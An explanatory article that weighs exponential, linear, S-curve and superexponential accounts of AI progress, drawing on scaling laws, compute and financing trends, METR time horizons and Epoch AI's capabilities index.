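# Is AI progress exponential or linear? Growth models, synthetic data, robotics and the forecasting record

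## What do the exponential and linear views of AI progress claim?

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems become more capable. People who follow the same systems describe it in incompatible ways. Some call it exponential and expect AI to match human experts at nearly everything within a few years. Others see gains of roughly constant size that require investment to multiply every year. Some researchers think the gains may soon tail off, while others expect them to speed up once AI does most of the work of building its successors. These views differ partly because people disagree about the future, and partly because they use the same phrase for several quantities and plot them on different axes.

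Most of the argument concerns language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict an enormous body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models.

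### The growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period: y = y₀ + at, where y₀ is the starting value and a is the amount added. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor g in each period: y = y₀gᵗ. Its doubling time, ln 2 / ln g, is constant. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time shrinks. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, y = y₀T/(T − t), which would reach infinity at the finite date T. An S-curve, or logistic curve or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Its usual formula is y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point.

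| Growth | Formula used here | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 2ᵗ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Hyperbolic | 7/(7 − t) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| S-curve | 20/(1 + 19 × 2⁻ᵗ) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

The hyperbolic row stays below every other row until period 6, when it equals the linear one. At period 7 the linear row reaches 8 and the hyperbolic row has no finite value. The first hyperbolic doubling takes 3.5 periods and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into seven periods. No physical quantity can follow such a formula to the end, but one might follow it for a while.

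A straight line on a chart of AI progress can mean linear or exponential growth, depending on the axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the linear row makes a straight line and the exponential row curves upwards. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The exponential row is then straight, while the linear row bends over and looks as if it were slowing down. The hyperbola still curves upwards, and the S-curve is almost straight before it flattens.

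The S-curve causes the most trouble for forecasters, for a reason that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace to the equation behind it:

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

While y is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt = ky, whose solution is an exponential. Early data therefore determine the growth rate k but contain almost no information about L. An exponential that multiplies by 1.87 in each period, instead of 2, stays within 2% of the first three S-curve values in the table, and few measurements of AI are that precise. Sandberg and colleagues also construct a more extreme case, in which growth doesn't slow until y reaches half the ceiling. Below that point, even unlimited perfect measurements would not be enough to distinguish one ceiling from another.

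Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a small simulation that used standard software to fit noisy points from an S-curve with a true ceiling of 1. With points only from before the inflection point, the software found no solution. With data running two time units past the inflection point, its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with three units, from 0.90 to 1.18. The noise was large relative to the earliest values, so cleaner data would give somewhat better estimates, but the ceiling would still become clear only once growth had begun to slow.

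### What counts as progress

"AI progress" can refer to inputs, to test scores, to the length of task that AI completes, or to effects in the world.

The inputs to building AI models (money, chips and electricity) grow exponentially. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Each year, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold and the computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter rises 2.5-fold.

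A model's score on a single benchmark cannot pass 100%, so it has to flatten. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which it can place models that took different tests. The best score on the index has risen linearly since the first reasoning models, by about 14 points a year. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The gain was 13.4 points in the first eleven months and 12.5 in the next ten. Growth in computing power is also called AI progress, but it is exponential. At fivefold a year, the computing power behind a leading model would have grown about sixteenfold over the same 21 months.

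The time horizon measures AI ability by task length. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On a linear axis, the time horizon curves steeply upwards. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this curve and the straight ECI line are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon to put it on a roughly linear scale. Whether ability grows linearly or exponentially then depends on which scale should count as measuring ability, and the measurements alone do not settle that.

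Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effects in the world, which include revenue, productivity and scientific results. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described one fast exponential in what models can do and another, which follows from it, in their spread through the economy. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He added that the curve could not go on forever, since "the GDP is only so large". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It acknowledges that the exercise is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology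 sector has plateaued, but gives it some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

Revenue is also a weak guide to AI's ability, since the sales of any successful new product multiply from a small base. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. Their output has sped up moderately, and it remains unclear whether the software's users are better off.

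### The positions

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the fullest recent statement of the exponential view. He writes that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". He thinks that if they hold for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He bases his case for binding regulation on that timing, because Congress can take several years to act.

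In the interview with Patel, he described the same curve as a climb from a bright high-school student to a college student to doctoral and professional work, with coding already further along. He used "the end of the exponential" to mean the approach to that country of geniuses, not a slowdown. He also described performance on mathematics contests as log-linear in training time, meaning each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. This is consistent with the sentence in the essay only if equal gains in test score correspond to ever larger gains in a model's usefulness. That may be true, but the scaling laws do not show it.

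The timing in Amodei's essay will have been wrong if nothing like the country of geniuses exists by mid-2028. He told Patel he was 90% confident that it would exist within ten years. Some of his remaining doubt concerns shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The rest concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He would be wrong if models mastered everything checkable but only part of that skill carried over to tasks that are hard to check.

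The linear view accepts the growth in inputs and denies that ability grows in the same way. Suppose that ability Q rises with the logarithm of computing power, Q = α + β ln C, and that computing power grows exponentially, C = C₀gᵗ. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

Q = α + β ln C₀ + (β ln g)t

which is a straight line in time. Returns diminish severely, since every further step costs a multiple of the last, yet nothing levels off. If investment grows more slowly, the line becomes shallower. Epoch AI's figures give a sense of how much shallower. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, and ln 1.49 is about a quarter of ln 5. If budgets froze and only the chips improved, the formula would give about a quarter of today's yearly gain, leaving aside better algorithms. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues along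 similar lines that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

Data from an index like the ECI would refute this view if the index bent upwards or flattened while computing power kept growing at the same rate. One result already fits the view poorly. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, against 14 for the reasoning models, although Epoch AI reports a single fivefold trend in training compute for the whole period since 2020. A defender can fairly reply that a new method occasionally raises β, but then the straight line holds only in the periods between new methods.

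People who expect AI progress to level off have a good theoretical argument, but so far they have predicted the slowdown too early. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport, 2025) reported that AI companies had seen diminishing returns from scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. The best ECI score then rose 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5 came out. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the argument more formally by fitting an S-curve to the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The paper proposes that each technology, first base-model scaling and then reasoning, follows its own S-curve, and that the product of these curves looks exponential only as long as new breakthroughs keep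 arriving. It also calls continued exponential growth plausible, and offers its model as an alternative that deserves equal consideration.

A run of new models above the fitted curve, without any new breakthrough to explain it, would count against them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released after their analysis departed from the curve. Such fits have failed this way before. Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasts from S-curves typically place the turning point close to the date of the forecast, and they cite decades of predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production.

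The limits on exponential growth are real. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* lists electricity and water, investors losing confidence, and public disillusionment. Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that sceptics should either model what will end this one or use a rule for total ignorance, which says that a trend lasts on average about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that is seven years old has a 7/(7 + s) chance of lasting at least s more years, so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. The rule is less useful than knowledge about chips and budgets, but it means that anyone who predicts an early end has to justify the date.

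The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up the acceleration view in three claims: within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. This view predicts superexponential growth. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project grants that exponential growth is much more common in general, but argues that METR's time horizon is an exception. One objection is that a hyperbola would require the horizon to reach infinity, but even a superintelligent system is finite, so its horizon might climb from 10 years to 1,000 and beyond without ever becoming infinite.

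If the view is right, the doubling time should keep shrinking. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This decline fits the view, but three figures cannot distinguish continuing acceleration from a single step up to a faster exponential. Greenblatt had thought that a horizon of eight hours was possible by August 2025, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. If the doubling time stopped falling while AI took over more and more of the research, that would be strong evidence against the view. Naam estimates from current data that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but says that he could be wrong and that the question needs better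 data.

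## Why might exponentially growing investment give only steady gains?

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The argument that this growth produces only steady gains is based on the same scaling laws that Amodei cites in support of the exponential view.

### How scaling laws work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 0 when p is 1. The average loss over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each parameter requires about six arithmetic operations per training token, two to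 make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The training compute C for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is therefore about 6ND operations.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth power laws, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. When they made the best use of a given amount of compute, C, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Reducing the remaining loss by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute.

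This formula would let the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms make up the reducible error. The second term comes from the limited number of parameters, and the third from the limited amount of training text.

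Gopher, a model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a reducible error of 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, most of it from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Its reducible error is about 0.25 (0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded), and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

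Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice to a flaw in the experiments. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model during training, following a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they were. The corrected rule scales parameters and text equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute.

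That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves out the cost of running the model. Developers have since trained small models on far more text than the ratio specifies, because small models are cheaper to run. Training on more text also makes these models more dependent on the finite supply of human writing.

With the best split of compute between parameters and text, both reducible terms in the 2022 formula shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The exponent on compute is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error. For Chinchilla, that reduction would be only about 4% of the total loss, because most of the loss is the irreducible floor.

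### From diminishing returns to a straight line

Suppose, more pessimistically, that the reducible error R falls only as C^−0.05. Substituting fivefold yearly growth in compute, as in the linear view's formula, gives

ln R = ln R₀ − (0.05 ln 5)t

where R₀ is the error at the start. Each year removes about 8% of the error that remains and costs five times as much compute as the year before. The logarithm of the error therefore improves steadily, but ability does so only if it tracks that logarithm. The table applies three possible relationships to the same scaling law.

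| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at fivefold growth | 0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Reducible error left | 100 | 89.1 | 79.4 | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| Ability as total fall in error | 0 | 10.9 | 20.6 | 29.2 | 36.9 |
| Ability as steps in the logarithm of error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ability proportional to R^−6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 |

Progress slows in the first of the three ability rows, is linear in the second and exponential in the third. The scaling law gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

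Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper, accepts the diminishing returns and uses them in his business reasoning. He told Patel that raising the share of a company's compute devoted to training from 50% to 70% increases training compute by a factor of only 1.4, and that because of "the log-linear setup" each extra dollar is worth much less. By the 2022 formula, that increase removes about 5% of the reducible error. Amodei still calls the growth in capability exponential, because he judges it by the work a model can do. Given the same returns, someone who holds the linear view calls only the funding exponential.

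A simple model of long tasks shows how both views could be right. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system fails each step with probability e, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/e. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the length of task the system can complete half the time. If e falls by a constant percentage each year, that length grows exponentially.

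However, if the failure rate fell in proportion to reducible error, with the exponent of 0.15, fivefold annual growth in compute would lengthen the tasks that models can complete by only 28% a year. Greenblatt gave a historical doubling time of about 210 days for the time horizon, which implies more than threefold growth a year. Either failures on tasks fall much faster than prediction error, or most of the gain comes from something this calculation leaves out, such as better algorithms, reinforcement learning or a model's ability to recover from its mistakes.

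The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla also shows that lower prediction error improves some abilities more than others. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large test collection. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67% in conceptual physics, up from Gopher's 49%, but only 32% in college mathematics, down from Gopher's 37%. Scores on single subjects are noisy, so the fall in mathematics may mean little, but the gains clearly differed between subjects.

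### Better algorithms multiply the compute

A developer can also get more from the same chips by using better methods. If a new method reaches a given level of ability with half the training compute, it doubles the developer's effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three fairly similar estimates, including a 2025 guess by Amodei. In these, the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a three- to fourfold gain a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a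 year by tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability.

These efficiency gains make the line steeper, but it stays straight. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fiftyfold, and the line is ln 50/ln 5 = 2.4 times as steep as with compute alone. It would curve upwards only if efficiency grew by a larger factor each year, for instance because AI was doing more of the research.

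Gains in algorithmic efficiency may depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments and survey of other work could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the rest appears to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so applying the result to leading models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the result holds at that scale, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms.

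Training compute alone cannot account for the steady rise in test scores, even if the straight line fits them well. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that AI ability had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better training data was the more likely explanation.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *AI data centers* track most of the physical and financial inputs. The table converts their doubling times to yearly growth and adds estimates for training compute, chip prices and software.

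| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency (best guess) | 10× |
| Training compute of leading models | 5× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |

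Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Across the industry, too, growth in training compute comes more from higher spending than from cheaper chips. The cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

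Training compute is doubling each year relative to the supply of new chips. This can continue only while the largest training runs take a rising share of the world's chips or last longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of all AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can rise about fourfold at most. That allows two more years of doubling, although a company can also move chips from serving customers to training. The supply of new chips was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, far faster than now. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

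### How long the growth can last

The case for a slowdown around 2030 rests on extrapolating these growth rates. The largest technology companies can afford a $10 billion training run, but another tenfold increase requires hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. Chip factories and power stations would have to expand on a similar scale, and the supply of skilled researchers is also limited. On this argument, growth in compute slows between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI by then earns enough to pay for the next increase or does enough research to make it unnecessary.

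Amodei's own figures lead to a similar date. He told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. All the power stations in the United States together generate about 500 gigawatts on average. Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, far below the growth in compute, and accepts that the size of the economy will eventually limit the growth in compute. Unlike the pessimists, he expects his "country of geniuses" to arrive before that happens.

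Building plans suggest that the largest data centres will grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so any larger site finished by then would probably have to be under construction already.

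Opinions differ on whether money will run out before power or chips do. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build. It puts the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion, assuming demand of 156 gigawatts, which is only about half of what Amodei's growth rate implies for 2029.

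Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since provided nearly all of that sum. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection.

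The deal shows that investors will lend against future AI revenue during a boom. Anthropic's annualised revenue then passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the arrangement has not yet been tested by weak revenue. If demand fell, Broadcom could lose sales and have to honour its guarantee at the same time. Larger companies may need outside money too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on reserves to keep expanding.

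### If investment stopped growing

A company that spent the same amount every year would still get more compute, because chips improve. Its compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4. The table shows how much of today's yearly gain would remain if ability rose with the logarithm of effective compute and algorithms kept improving at a fixed rate. The middle row uses the midpoint of Amodei's range for future economic growth.

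| Growth in spending on training | No algorithmic gains | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% a year | 33% | 60% | 73% |
| None | 25% | 55% | 69% |

The right-hand columns are optimistic if Gundlach and colleagues are correct, because algorithms would then improve more slowly as compute growth fell. Researchers would also have less additional compute for testing new ideas. With spending frozen, progress would therefore probably run at between a quarter and two-thirds of its present pace. The gains from chips would also arrive unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was almost flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

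## Can any measure of AI capability show the shape of progress?

People who think progress is linear rely mainly on the ECI, and those who think it is exponential rely mainly on the time horizon, so their dispute depends partly on what an index point or an hour measures. Companies often announce new models with percentage scores instead, which are worse than either measure for judging a growth rate.

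The newsletter Understanding AI traces how models approached the ceiling on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%. Scores then nearly doubled from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, and they cannot double again because the maximum is 100%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered correctly throughout could not score much above 93%. Scores would flatten just below that level whether progress was steady or explosive.

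Statisticians avoid the ceiling by converting a success rate p into odds, p/(1 − p), which can grow without limit. As the success rate rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 99. METR and Epoch AI both base their measures on the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts the logarithm of the odds back into a probability.

### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed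 up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, METR used times from skilled professionals, who earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. In the largest group of tasks, only 286 of about 460 attempts passed screening, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful attempt.

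An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each system has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

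Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of success were four times as high on tasks about a quarter as long. For this model, doubling the length of a task therefore halves the odds. The curve predicts a success rate of about a third on two-hour tasks and a fifth on four-hour tasks.

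The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A single task's length is also only a loose guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

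The hours also depend on whose work is timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. This affects what a two-hour horizon means much more than it affects the growth rate. If people needed only a tenth of the measured time for every task, all the horizons would be a tenth as long and the doubling time would be the same.

The choice of tasks can change the measured growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The measured ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-4 therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4.

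Long tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. METR now warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

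### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI requires no human timings. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same table of results. The basic formula is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the test. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply success rises with ability. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as one large question and a model's score on it as P. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

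The formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and another scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are three units apart, and so are the first two models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch AI does this for many models and benchmarks at once, by finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, yet the resulting abilities rise linearly over time.

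The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. Epoch AI's original scale used larger units, and the best models gained about 0.6 of them a year, compared with 14 points a year on today's scale. Individual scores are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which equals about half a year of progress at the current rate.

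### The same progress on three scales

Suppose that five ECI points always go with one doubling of the time horizon:

h = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

Here E is the ECI score, and h₀ is the horizon at the starting score E₀. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The table starts from an invented horizon of 7.5 minutes at 125 points. Its last row assumes that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

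| Months | 0 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 |
| 50% time horizon | 7.5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

The three rows describe the same models, but the ECI rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially and the success rate follows an S-curve. Progress might seem to have begun slowing after the first year to someone who saw only the success rate, or to be accelerating rapidly to someone who saw only the time horizon.

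### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time, t, makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log t), that was the same for all the systems. The curve could bend to fit the data, but longer tasks could never become easier.

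It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task is hardly any harder for AI systems than a 5-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Across the flat stretch, a model's horizon can double almost four times with little improvement in the model.

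Nguyen and Fithian checked that the bend was more than noise by fitting the curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, repeating this five times. Their estimates were better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was greatest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from around the time of GPT-4, while the two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

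They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially, but a burst of doublings in the flat stretch does not necessarily mean ability was growing faster then. They also calculated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on its tasks better than it tracks the length of task that AI can complete.

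The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch beyond that point, a small gain in ability could make horizons jump, and if it gets steeper, horizons could stall while ability keeps rising.

### The problem of equal intervals

Correcting the curve still does not establish how much capability a unit of difficulty represents. In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does, where one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but showing that progress is steady or accelerating also requires comparing the sizes of the gains.

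The ECI uses the logistic function to define the distances between models. With the steepness, a, equal to 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis accepts that a different function would probably change only the details. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

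People also design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and from 2024 many of these tested the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models had learned. At about the same time, the leading models were moving from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones, which may separate strong and weak models more sharply. Growth in both the ECI and the time horizon appeared to speed up in 2024. Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused part of the speed-up in both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster AI progress than it seems.

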